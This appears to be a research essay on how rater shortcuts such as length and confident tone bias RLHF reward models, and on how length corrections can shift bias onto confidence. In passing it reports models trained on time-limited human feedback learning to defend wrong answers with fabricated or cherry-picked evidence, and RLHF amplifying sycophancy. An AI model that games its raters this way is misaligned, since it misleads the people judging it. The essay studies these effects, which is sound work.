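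People who agreed with each other had read about as much of the text (58% of the words) as people who disagreed (57%). The paper concludes that skimming doesn't necessarily harm quality, but people would also agree if they took the same shortcut.

People who disagreed had read slightly more slowly than those who agreed, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, so slow reading wasn't a sign of reliable judgment either. They may have slowed down because those pairs were harder. These results don't show whether any of this reading behavior reflects low effort, or whether it adds noise or a pattern to the choices.

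### Handing the task to a language model

A rater can also paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. It isn't clear how many raters do this, but their choices would follow a pattern set by the chatbot's biases.

Mikhailov and colleagues compared the judgments of twelve language models with those of their human annotators. Ten of the models favored longer answers more often than the annotators did, so raters who copied these models' judgments would make people's preference for length look stronger than it is. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with an answer-writing model from the same family, the judge favored that model's answers. If raters used a developer's own chatbot to judge answers, the developer might therefore conclude that people prefer the chatbot's style.

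Asking raters to justify their choices probably wouldn't help much, because the models could give supporting reasons even for verdicts that people disagreed with. If many raters used the same chatbot, they would also agree with each other unusually often, and a manager could mistake this for quality.

### The missing measurement

No published study found so far measures whether people comparing chatbot answers rely more on length as a session goes on. In the closest study, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated comparisons after three days, which doesn't show how their judgments change within a session. The study also excluded 151 of 972 judgments for reasons such as failed attention checks, and low effort would be most visible in judgments like those.

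Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose looking for drift within sessions, though they focus mainly on distress. They suspect that raters under sustained strain come to favor emotionally validating answers, but present no measurements. They note that preference datasets often include timestamps and sometimes rater IDs, but usually don't record time on task, breaks or workload. The companies that run the rating software probably have much of this information.

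A useful dataset would record who made each choice, when they made it, how many pairs they had already judged and when they took breaks. It would also include the length of both answers and a separate, careful judgment of their quality. Each rater should see the pairs in a different random order. An analyst could then estimate how much weight each rater gives to quality and to length at different points in a session, and so distinguish raters whose choices become more random from those who rely more on length.

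Randomly timed breaks would help separate fatigue from learning, since a rest should reduce fatigue but not erase most of what the rater has learned. The analysis should also follow the same people throughout, because bored raters may leave early and make performance look steadier over time than it was.

The public data from the ten-pair study may already allow a first check of whether people pick the longer answer more or less often as they go on. Each person saw the pairs in random order, and there are about 1,500 choices from the first five positions and 1,500 from the last five. If the choices are treated as independent, that sample has a good chance of revealing a change of about five percentage points. However, the check would cover only each person's first ten pairs, and a professional rater might judge that many in a morning.

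## How a shortcut inflates the reward margin

If some raters switched to judging by length, a reward model would learn to reward length, and its margins for quality would probably shrink. A short calculation with the Bradley–Terry formula illustrates this, using made-up raters and percentages.

### Mixing attentive and inattentive raters

Suppose one answer in every pair is better, always by the same amount. The longer answer is sometimes the better one and sometimes the worse one. An attentive rater ignores length and picks the better answer 73.1% of the time, which gives a reward margin of ln(0.731/0.269) = 1.0. A rater who answers at random picks the better answer half the time, which gives a margin of 0. A rater who goes by length picks the longer answer 95% of the time, which gives a margin of 2.94 in favor of the longer answer.

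Now suppose that attentive raters make 80% of the choices and inattentive raters make the other 20%, with pairs assigned at random. A reward model trained on everyone's choices is fitted to the average of the raters' probabilities, as Dong and colleagues explain. So we have to average the probabilities first and then convert the result to a margin.

| The inattentive 20% | Kind of pair | Share choosing the better answer | Margin |
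|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at random | Any | 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.685 | 0.78 |
| Pick the longer answer | Better answer is longer | 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.775 | 1.24 |
| Pick the longer answer | Better answer is shorter | 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.595 | 0.38 |

Raters who choose at random lower the reward margin by the same amount on every pair. Raters who always choose the longer answer raise the margin when that answer is better and lower it when it is worse. The drop is larger than the rise because attentive raters already pick the better answer most of the time, which leaves little room for the margin to increase.

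A reward model that can recognize both quality and length will explain these choices with a weight for each. If the score is a weighted sum of features, Sun and colleagues note, fitting the Bradley–Terry model is the same as running a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers. In this case there are two equations:

quality + length = 1.24

quality − length = 0.38

The solution is a quality weight of 0.81 and a length weight of 0.43. If every rater had been attentive, the weights would have been 1 and 0. The shortcut therefore inflates the reward margin only for differences in length. The quality weight falls because a fifth of the choices no longer depend on quality.

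These weights don't depend on how often the longer answer is better, as long as both kinds of pair occur, but the average margin in favor of the better answer does. If the longer answer is better in 72% of pairs, the average margin is 1.0, the same as with only attentive raters, so a developer who tracked only the average would not notice the problem.

The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of inattentive raters.

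| Inattentive share | Quality weight if they answer at random | Quality weight if they follow length | Length weight if they follow length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| 40% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

Random raters and length-followers reduce the quality weight by similar amounts, but only length-followers create a weight for length. Once length-followers make up more than about 34% of the pool, the length weight exceeds the quality weight, and the reward model scores a long, worse answer above a short, better one. Random raters could not reverse this order at any share below 100%.

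The calculation also assumes that the reward model can recognize quality. If it could recognize only length, and the longer answer was better in 70% of pairs, attentive raters alone would produce a length margin of 0.37, because length would stand in for quality. With 20% length-followers, the margin would be 0.68. A more capable reward model would lose less information about quality, but as Dong and colleagues point out, it can't remove conflicts between raters.

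### From the margin to the assistant's behavior

A length weight of 0.43 may seem small, but training can magnify it. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the assistant close to the model it started from. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that, at the theoretical end point of such training, an extra margin multiplies the odds of producing one answer over another by

exp(extra margin / strength of the penalty)

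An extra 0.43 in the reward margin multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 1.5 when the penalty strength is 1, and by about 70 when it is 0.1. Real training usually stops short of this end point, so the actual effect could be much smaller.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, trained a language model on votes from 60 simulated annotators. They ended each answer with a signature, and the annotators, on average, moderately favored answers signed with a woman's name. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Training amplified the bias, raising the probability the model gave women's names from about 0.5 to 0.96.

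The effect of a cue depends on the pairs that differ in it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies answers that agree with a user's false belief. It proves that only comparisons of an agreeing answer with a correcting one can create a reward gap between the two groups. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices, the direction of the gap depends on the average log-odds over those pairs, not on how many of them each side wins. For example, suppose agreeing answers get 60% of the votes in each of nine pairs and 1% in a tenth. They win nine of the ten pairs, but their average log-odds is slightly negative (−0.09), so the reward model would on average favor correction.

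Near-certain choices therefore carry a lot of weight, so the margin depends on how the developer distributes the work among raters. If the two answers in each pair are equally good and length-followers make 20% of the choices on every topic, the longer answer wins 59% of the time and has a margin of 0.36. If they instead make all the choices on a fifth of the topics, the margin is 2.94 on those topics and 0 on the rest, which averages 0.59. A few careless raters could therefore do more harm if they specialize in certain topics than if they work across all of them.

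Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the reward gap predicts what happens under optimization. For each question, they scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. When they sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. This supports the link from reward gap to behavior, but it doesn't show that inattentive raters caused the gaps, since people may sincerely like being agreed with.

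### What a consistent choice measures

Someone with a strong preference will usually choose consistently, but someone who is just following an easy rule may too. Consistent choices alone are therefore not enough to infer a strong preference.

When a rater who picks the longer answer goes from slipping on 5% of pairs to slipping on 1%, their reward margin rises from 2.94 to 4.60. A bigger screen alone might cause this change, even if the rater cares no more about length. They may not care about length at all, and might be happy to pick the shorter answer if asked. An attentive rater may care a great deal about accuracy but have a margin of only 1.0 because accuracy is hard to judge.

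Inferring a real preference from consistent choices is safer when the same person weighs the answers each time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on "much better" choices because people repeated their "slightly better" choices so unreliably. This is sensible when people judge answers to their own questions. But if some raters simply pick the longer answer, selecting for consistency would favor their choices over those of attentive raters.

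Fast responses can be misleading in a similar way. Kaufmann and colleagues tried using them as a sign of strong preference. When they compared response times without grouping them by annotator and text length, the method did worse on one test than a baseline that used random preference strengths. They suggest that the method may have treated poor labels from annotators who were always fast as strong preferences, or treated choices between long texts as weak preferences because the texts took longer to read.

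### When a rater never slips

If a rater always picks the longer answer, there is no finite margin that fits best. With a length weight of w, the probability of picking the longer answer n times in a row is

likelihood = sigmoid(w)ⁿ

If a rater follows the shortcut in all 20 choices, the probability of those choices under the reward model is 0.38 when the shortcut's weight, w, is 3, 0.87 when w is 5 and 0.999 when w is 10. Raising w always improves the fit a little, so its estimate goes to infinity, which statisticians call separation.

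Software doesn't always warn users when an estimate is infinite. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted the Bradley–Terry model to 262 basketball games, including 17 straight losses by the Philadelphia 76ers. The program gave the team a score of −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97 and no warning. The true estimate was minus infinity, and −19.24 was the value at which the program stopped. A standard test using these numbers would find no evidence that Philadelphia was worse than San Antonio, which had won 13 of its 17 games.

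A common remedy is to add a penalty that keeps the estimate finite. For a single weight, the one that Kosmidis and Firth study amounts to adding half a choice to each outcome:

| Choices, all for the longer answer | Calculation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ln(20.5 / 0.5) | 3.71 |
| 200 | ln(200.5 / 0.5) | 5.99 |
| 2,000 | ln(2,000.5 / 0.5) | 8.29 |

The margin is now finite, but it grows with the number of labels. A rater who has labeled 200 pairs gets a much larger margin than one who has labeled 20, even though both care equally about length. If a rater slips on 5% of pairs, the same correction gives a margin of 2.56 after 20 choices and 2.90 after 200, approaching 2.94 as the number of choices increases.

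Pooling raters also keeps the estimate finite, because attentive raters sometimes pick the shorter answer. In the original mix, if the 20% who follow length always picked the longer answer, the length weight would rise only from 0.43 to 0.48. An infinite estimate is mainly a risk when one rater labels all the pairs of some kind, or when the developer estimates a separate quantity for each rater. Ferrara and colleagues, for example, estimate each rater's bias toward a feature, and for a given model this estimate diverges if the rater always picked the answer with that feature.

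### Independent and shared errors

Collecting more labels reduces chance variation but not the bias from length-followers. When the better answer is shorter, the share choosing it in the original mix is 0.595. The standard error of that share is about 0.05 with 100 choices and about 0.005 with 10,000. At both sample sizes, length-followers pull the share 0.136 below the attentive raters' 0.731.

If 20% of raters answer at random, the reward margin settles at 0.78 instead of 1.0, no matter how many labels the developer collects. But with enough labels, the reward model can still identify the better answer if those raters are spread evenly over the pairs.

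Some experimental evidence supports this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) generated 300,000 labels with Bradley–Terry noise, which made 33.6% of them differ from the noiseless labels. Performance varied with the number of comparisons in the same general form as without noise, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper suggests that more samples are needed for the noise to average out. Bradley–Terry noise is a favorable case, because its errors fall mostly on close pairs and don't favor any feature of the text.

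Robustness tests often model inattention as random. For example, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaces some labels with arbitrary ones, which it says might result from fatigue or inattention. It also simulates annotators who consistently overstate or understate the strength of their preferences. Neither test includes a rater who follows a cue in the text, such as length, so a method could pass both and still learn to reward longer responses.

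Raters who have never spoken to each other can still share errors in this sense if they happen to use the same shortcut. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish these shared errors from correlation between raters who work under the same conditions, which makes estimates less precise. In their example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose 0.1 for illustration and note that nobody has measured this correlation among raters of AI answers.

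Opposite shortcuts can cancel out. If 10% of raters always aim for the longer answer and 10% for the shorter one, and both groups slip equally often, their combined choices split evenly and have the same effect as if all 20% chose at random. If 15% aim for the longer answer and 5% for the shorter one, the length weight is 0.21, about half of what it would be if all 20% aimed for the longer one.

Opposite shortcuts cancel out only if the two groups of raters use the same cue and judge the same kinds of pairs. If one group prefers long answers but judges only essays, and the other prefers short answers but judges only code, the reward model could learn to favor long essays and short code. Shortcuts based on different cues don't cancel. Some raters might go by length and others by headings, and since long answers often have more headings, the two shortcuts could reinforce each other.

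Ferrara and colleagues planted two biases in their simulation, one based on the gender associated with a name and one toward names associated with Black people. They made one of the three groups of annotators lean against names associated with Black people, which partly cancelled the second bias. Its average was 1.13 in log-odds, but it was only 0.70 in the pooled votes. DPO still raised the probability of these names from about 0.52 to 0.99, so the partial cancellation gave little protection.

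### Regularization

Regularization, which penalizes large weights, keeps estimates finite and can stop a reward model from overfitting to a few labels. But it doesn't solve the problem, because a general penalty shrinks the quality weight along with the length weight.

If both kinds of pair are equally common in the original mix and the developer adds 0.05 × (quality² + length²) to the average loss, the quality weight falls from 0.81 to 0.54 and the length weight from 0.43 to 0.27. The length weight was 53% of the quality weight before the penalty and is 50% after it. A penalty on length alone would work better, but the developer would first have to decide that the raters' apparent preference for length was a mistake.

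The penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't solve the problem either. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) considers DPO when one answer always beats another. The Bradley–Terry model then implies an infinite difference in reward. The penalty can slow training, but however strong it is, the trained model should end up never producing the losing answer. Stopping early would limit the damage, but it would also limit what the model learns about quality.

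### Richer models of the raters

Another option is to estimate a separate scale for each rater, so that the reward model relies more on reliable people. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST, DON'T TRUST, OR FLIP*, do this for simulated experts who compare the behavior of robots and other agents. The scale rises for experts who agree with the current reward, moves toward zero for those who seem random, and becomes negative for those who consistently disagree. A length-follower can therefore be scored as reliable, because they will agree with any reward that already favors length. This can happen even if the reward starts out tracking quality perfectly. If the longer answer is better in 90% of pairs, the length-follower picks the better answer 86% of the time and gets a scale of 1.8, compared with 1.0 for an attentive rater. The length-follower gets the larger scale whenever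 the longer answer is better in more than about 76% of pairs. If length and quality are unrelated and the attentive majority has already set the reward, the length-follower's scale falls to about zero, as intended. Hosseini and colleagues call their method "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". In their simulations, it found the right reward in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one who consistently preferred the worse option, and in none with one reliable expert and three who preferred the worse option.

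The scale can also vary from one comparison to the next. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) ask a language model how likely it is that each choice reflects a cognitive bias, and lower the scale for choices that are more likely to be biased. The estimate depends on which answer the person chose, so someone who avoids the bias keeps their full influence. In most of their experiments, biased choices outnumbered sound ones three to one, and the method made the trained model less likely to prefer biased answers.

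The outside judgment can change which answer wins. When three votes in four favor the biased answer, an ordinary fit gives that answer a margin of 1.10. If the developer sets the scale to 0.05 for those votes and 0.95 for the others, the sound answer wins by about 2.5. The language model's judgment then overrides the majority vote, which helps only if that judgment is right. Horter and colleagues also corrected the model's errors using 20 labeled examples of each bias, so the corrections didn't come from the raters' votes either.

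We can't tell from the votes alone whether a preference that all raters share is a bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove this for a model in which each rater has their own bias toward a chosen feature. Suppose length is worth nothing, two raters have no bias toward it, and a third has a bias of 2.94. Or suppose length is worth 1 point, the first two raters undervalue it by 1, and the third overvalues it by 1.94. Both accounts predict the same choices. We can learn from those choices that the third rater favors length more than the others, but not how much length is really worth.

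*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a more flexible approach that gives each person their own weights on a shared set of reward features. It could represent a length-follower as someone who puts nearly all their weight on length. A jury of these personal reward models then votes on candidate answers. If the length-follower's model were on the jury, its vote would count like any other, because the weights don't show whether the person read the answers.

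Checking raters against each other has the same limitation. *STABLEVAL* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability by assuming that raters' errors are independent once the correct label is known, but acknowledges that this may fail when biases are correlated. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI judges, instead estimates how likely it is that judges agree because the label is right or because they share a bias. It updates these estimates as new judgments come in and uses them to decide whether to collect more. Adding another judge with the same bias would do little to distinguish the two explanations.

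Ferrara and colleagues deal with the missing information by choosing a target for how common the feature should be. The default target is how common it was in the starting model, and the developer can set a different one. On the simulated names, this method removed 81–95% of the shift that DPO had caused. However, it works only for features the developer has named in advance, and by default it keeps any bias the starting model already had. They suggest that a developer could instead estimate the shared bias from a small set of judgments by people known to be unbiased.

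## Length and confidence as shortcuts in AI preference data

In three datasets, human raters chose the longer of two AI answers about 57–58% of the time, only somewhat more often than chance. Raters also seem to favor answers with a confident tone, partly because it makes errors harder to notice. Both attentive and inattentive raters could produce either effect. Reward models learn versions of both preferences, and correcting for one can make another problem worse.

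### How often people choose the longer answer

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Findeis and colleagues of how well a "prefer the longer answer" rule predicts people's choices. The rule matched 57.1% of human choices on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, another dataset of human ratings of chatbots, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The figure is similar for HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a test set drawn from it in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, and people had chosen the longer answer in 58% of the test set's pairs.

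The average gap in length is small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reanalyzed HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 169,000 pairs, and found that the chosen text was longer by an average of 2.87 words, or 16 characters. Because the choices are old, this is weak evidence about raters in 2026. The average lengths (956 characters for chosen text and 940 for rejected) also seem to cover the whole conversation. The earlier turns are the same on both sides, so they don't affect the 16-character gap, but they make it look smaller as a percentage.

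AI judges seem to favor longer answers more than people do. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) presents a Chinese preference dataset with labels from both professional raters and the AI model GPT-4o. The table gives the average length, in characters, of the preferred and rejected answers.

| Who judged | Part of the data | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Benchmark, public prompts | 438 | 454 |
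| People | Benchmark, real user requests | 437 | 446 |
| People | Training data | 440 | 433 |
| GPT-4o | Training data | 458 | 394 |

In the benchmark, the answers people preferred were slightly shorter on average than the ones they rejected, while GPT-4o's preferred answers were 16% longer, despite instructions to ignore length. People and GPT-4o labeled different sets of requests, so the comparison isn't exact, but it agrees with the *PRIMEAPE* result that most AI judges favored longer answers more than human annotators did. Developers often mix human and AI labels, so a reward model's bias toward longer answers may come partly from AI judges rather than tired people.

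### Longer answers win only up to a point

Wen and colleagues also checked how people's preferences changed with the difference in length between two answers. People tended to choose the longer answer when it was moderately longer, but the shorter one when the difference was large. Neither tendency was very strong.

A large difference in length is easier to see than a small one, so a rater who picks the longer answer on sight should do so most reliably when the gap is largest. The Cheems choices show the opposite pattern, so a fixed preference for the longer answer can't explain them.

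The working conditions also make carelessness a less likely explanation. Each of the 29 raters made about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, and could look things up. Two people judged each request independently, and other teams then reviewed some of the work. If people still lean toward longer answers under these conditions, at least at moderate gaps, a length effect can occur even when raters are attentive.

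The reversal could reflect careful reading or another shortcut. A careful rater would notice if very long answers were padded, but a hurried rater might reject them just because they look tiresome to read.

### Three explanations for the same 58%

Raters may value length for its own sake, perhaps because they like thorough answers. Longer answers may also tend to be better in other ways, so that raters who care only about quality end up choosing them. Or some raters may look at length instead of reading. Each of these could produce the 58% in HH-RLHF, as some illustrative numbers show:

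| Explanation | One way to get 58% |
|---|---|
| Raters value length | Everyone reads both answers, and length adds 0.32 to the reward margin |
| Length tracks quality | Raters ignore length and pick the better answer 73.1% of the time, and the longer answer is better in 67% of pairs |
| Length replaces reading | Raters who pick the longer answer 95% of the time make 18% of the choices, and the rest have no leaning either way |

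The share of length-followers could be zero, or it could be higher than 18% if the other raters leaned toward shorter answers.

The figures for Chatbot Arena, PRISM and HH-RLHF can't distinguish between these three explanations, because nobody varied an answer's length while keeping its content the same, and the figures include no record of what people read. Oprea and Bâra found that giving a reward model the answer's length as an extra input raised its accuracy at predicting human choices from 72% to 75%, while a toxicity score raised it to 78%. But length would help predict choices under any of the three explanations.

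Some evidence suggests that length often reflects real value. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Bu and colleagues on requests where annotators favor the longer response. Two methods of suppressing a reward model's preference for length more than doubled its failure rate on these requests. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a finding that reward scores rise with length when the extra words add information. These results don't rule out shortcuts among raters, but they make it unsafe to treat every preference for length as a mistake.

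A length effect alone is therefore not evidence of inattention. The Cheems result is the most informative because it is evidence against one particular rule, but it doesn't show whether the raters valued length itself or found the moderately longer answers better.

### Confident tone and unnoticed errors

The evidence on confident tone looks more like the result of a shortcut, because it concerns errors that people miss. In work first released in 2023, Hosking and colleagues found that people were less likely to detect factual errors in more assertive answers. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the effect appeared both when the researchers manipulated assertiveness and when they only measured it. The manipulation matters because naturally assertive answers may differ in other ways that make errors hard to spot.

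Lamparth and colleagues cite two later studies, from 2024 and 2026, which found that raters in preference datasets are biased against expressions of uncertainty. They also cite a later study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (a different team from the one behind Cheems) of models trained on feedback from people with limited time. The models learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it fabricated or cherry-picked. Human approval rose while correctness barely changed.

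In HH-RLHF, Oprea and Bâra found almost no correlation between people's choices and two aspects of tone, positive sentiment (0.017) and markers of politeness (−0.007), but they didn't measure confidence.

The same three explanations apply to tone. Raters may value a direct answer because it is easier to use, and when two answers are equally correct, most people would reasonably prefer the one without "I'm not entirely sure." Confident answers may also be better. Language models tend to hedge and elaborate more when they are uncertain, and these answers contain fewer of the right facts, so a rater who treats hedging as a warning sign will often be right.

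The missed errors are harder to explain by taste, since people who want correct answers gain nothing from overlooking a mistake, but they don't show that raters made little effort. One rater may skip the fact-check because the answer sounds confident. Another may read every word, lack the knowledge to see the problem, and find the confident version more persuasive. In Krosnick's terms, the first rater lacks motivation and the second lacks ability. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to record what raters read or looked up, or test whether more time or better pay made them catch more errors.

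Length and confidence can also pull in opposite directions, because hedging takes extra words. If raters like both long answers and confident ones, the hedged answers will gain from their length and lose from their tone. A small overall length effect could therefore hide a larger preference for length. (This is an inference from how models write, and none of these studies tested it on human choices.)

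### What reward models learn from the two cues

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how length and confidence affect the scores of five reward models while holding correctness fixed. This is easier to test with reward models than with people, who may get tired or suspicious when scoring thousands of altered answers.

The length test used school math problems. It paired a wrong answer (184 words on average) first with a correct answer of similar length (171 words), then with a padded version of that correct answer (477 words). A reward model that scores answers only on correctness should pick the correct one equally often in both comparisons.

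The oldest of the five models, based on DeBERTa, did little better than chance when the answers were similar in length but usually picked the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models were instead more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

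Whether a model scores longer answers higher or lower also depends on the task. On RewardBench 2, a broad test set, the correlation between reward and length was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for the newer Skywork-Llama-8B. So a model can penalize padding in math and still tend to give longer answers higher scores elsewhere. These correlations pool answers to different requests, and some of the longer answers may have deserved their scores.

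Zhao and colleagues found that reward rose steeply with length for short answers, then leveled off, and in some cases fell slightly for very long ones. This loosely resembles the Cheems pattern, in which people preferred answers that were longer but not much longer. The two aren't directly comparable, because the first concerns an answer's own length and the second concerns the difference in length between two answers.

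Fein and colleagues tested the effect of confidence by comparing "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…", each followed by the same answer. Ideally, a reward model would prefer the direct version when the answer is correct and the hedged version when it is wrong. All five reward models significantly preferred the direct version even when the answer was wrong. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

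This experiment isolates tone much better than the human choice data do, but it doesn't show where the reward models got their preference. They may have learned it from inattentive raters, attentive raters who like direct answers, AI labels, or training data in which confident answers were more often right.

### Why trained models write longer answers

Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that RLHF dramatically amplified a slight length skew in the preference data. They also cite Park and colleagues, who found that direct preference optimization (DPO) could produce answers longer than those in its training data.

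The growth in length is sometimes modest. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against Skywork-Llama-8B without correcting for length, its answers grew from 192 to 204 tokens (words or parts of words). But they capped answers at 256 tokens during training, which left little room for more growth.

Longer answers can also result from training that doesn't involve human preferences. Some developers score answers against a checklist written in advance. In one such experiment, items that rewarded answers for including something made up 90% of the total weight, and longer answers satisfied more of them. The trained model wrote longer answers, and judges working without the checklist rated it higher than the original model only for completeness. They rated it lower for factual accuracy, relevance and overall quality.

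DPO may itself make a model's answers longer. It computes an answer's implied reward by summing a term for each token, and some researchers argue that this sum tends to grow with length. Park and colleagues found that implied reward was only weakly related to length on the original preference data but much more strongly related on the trained model's answers. An increase in the length of a chatbot's answers is therefore poor evidence that its raters were taking shortcuts.

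### What length corrections achieve

The simplest correction is to balance the data so that the longer answer wins as often as it loses. Wen and colleagues did this with their GPT-4o labels by discarding some pairs from the larger group. The resulting reward model's agreement with human raters rose from 77.8% to 79.0% of pairs for public prompts and from 74.3% to 76.8% for user requests. Balancing makes sense here because GPT-4o had favored length more than people did.

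Results are worse when the labels already come from people. Singhal and colleagues balanced WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to questions. According to Lamparth and colleagues, this cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy at predicting held-out choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. When Bu and colleagues repeated the method on the same dataset, accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, so the size of the accuracy loss is uncertain.

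Such a drop is hard to interpret because accuracy here means agreement with the raters, including any who chose by length. On the HH-RLHF test set, a reward model that only counted words would be right on every pair where people chose the longer answer and wrong on nearly all the others, for an overall accuracy of about 58%. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to estimate how reward depends on length and used it to remove that dependence. Accuracy fell on the pairs where the longer answer had won and rose on the others, with a slight loss overall. They argue that the correction removed a shortcut without making the reward model worse at judging answers. That is plausible, but accuracy would also fall if the correction had removed a real preference for detail.

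Other methods change the reward model itself. Fein and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on pairs of correct answers, one concise and one padded, and averaged the differences. This gave them a direction that roughly represents length. They removed that direction from the activity before the model computed its score. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

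They did the same for hedging, which reduced the penalty for uncertainty in all five models. They also measured how well a reward model's preference for statements of high, medium or low confidence correlated with how often it identified the right answer. Removing the confidence directions at full strength raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The correction apparently removed some useful information from the second model's preference for confidence.

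A correction can also succeed on one measure but fail on a more important one. In 2025, Zeyu Huang and colleagues published a calibration method that estimates the typical reward for each length and subtracts it. Lamparth and colleagues applied this method to the five reward models and compared it with the one from *One Bias After Another*. They generated 64 answers to each of several hundred open-ended requests. The table shows the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same request.

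| Reward model | No correction | Length direction removed | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 |

When Lamparth and colleagues pooled the answers to all requests, calibration cut the average size of the correlation with length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a developer who uses a reward model to pick the best answer compares only answers to the same request. In those comparisons, calibration made three of the five models depend more on length than before, favoring shorter answers.

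The differences in the quality of the selected answers were smaller. In a comparison that adjusts for length, calibration improved the selected answers for two reward models, worsened them for two, and left them about the same for the fifth. Removing the length direction improved them for four and worsened them for one. Lamparth and Fein are lead authors on both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

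### When a correction shifts the problem to another cue

Even a length correction that works as intended can have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues repeated their training run while subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for every token, with two penalty strengths and four runs of each. They then asked the models 1,000 trivia questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right.

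| Measure | Before training | No length penalty | Weaker penalty | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on a multiple-choice test | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

With the stronger length penalty, the model's answers were shorter, but it was more confident and more often wrong. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty seems to be responsible. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because correcting one bias shifts training pressure onto another. In their explanation, hedging takes extra words and also earns a lower reward, so training with a length penalty discourages it in two ways.

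The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, but 15 of the 19 extra points came from a drop in accuracy rather than a rise in stated confidence. It isn't clear why a preference for confident answers would make a model less accurate on trivia. The experiment used one language model, one reward model and one set of training requests, and the accuracy estimate for the stronger penalty is imprecise (between 29% and 52%). Lamparth and colleagues didn't directly check whether the reward model gave the trained model higher scores for sounding confident.

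Their mathematical model shows how substitution can happen in principle. Suppose the reward is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality. Each varies across the starting model's answers along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. As usual, a penalty keeps the trained model close to the starting model. If the developer removes length from the reward, the averages after training change by

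change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / (strength of the penalty)

change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / (strength of the penalty)

If longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.3, and the penalty strength is 1, removing the reward for length raises average confidence by 0.3 standard deviations. If longer answers also tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.2, average quality falls by 0.2 standard deviations. Confidence rises even though the reward for it is unchanged, because the reward for length had been favoring longer, more hedged answers.

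These correlations are properties of the starting model's answers, so a developer can't find them by testing the reward model on a different fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four starting models for which every such test gives identical results. The same correction succeeds with the first, succeeds with the second but has a side effect on another cue, shifts the bias and lowers quality with the third, and only lowers quality with the fourth. Developers therefore need to use the corrected reward model to train a model or select answers, then measure the resulting answers, including for cues that the correction didn't target.

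Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference learning and found that none reported enough to rule out that the correction had replaced one shortcut with another. Many of the corrections improved the final answers by at least one measure, but none of the 30 works checked whether the trained model had become more confident.

Penalizing length might encourage flattery as well as confidence. Lamparth and colleagues also analyzed 14,375 chatbot answers to people who had described a personal conflict online and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. In their training runs, however, the length penalty had no significant effect on how often the model gave in when a user challenged its answer.

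### Why removing length doesn't restore the missing judgment

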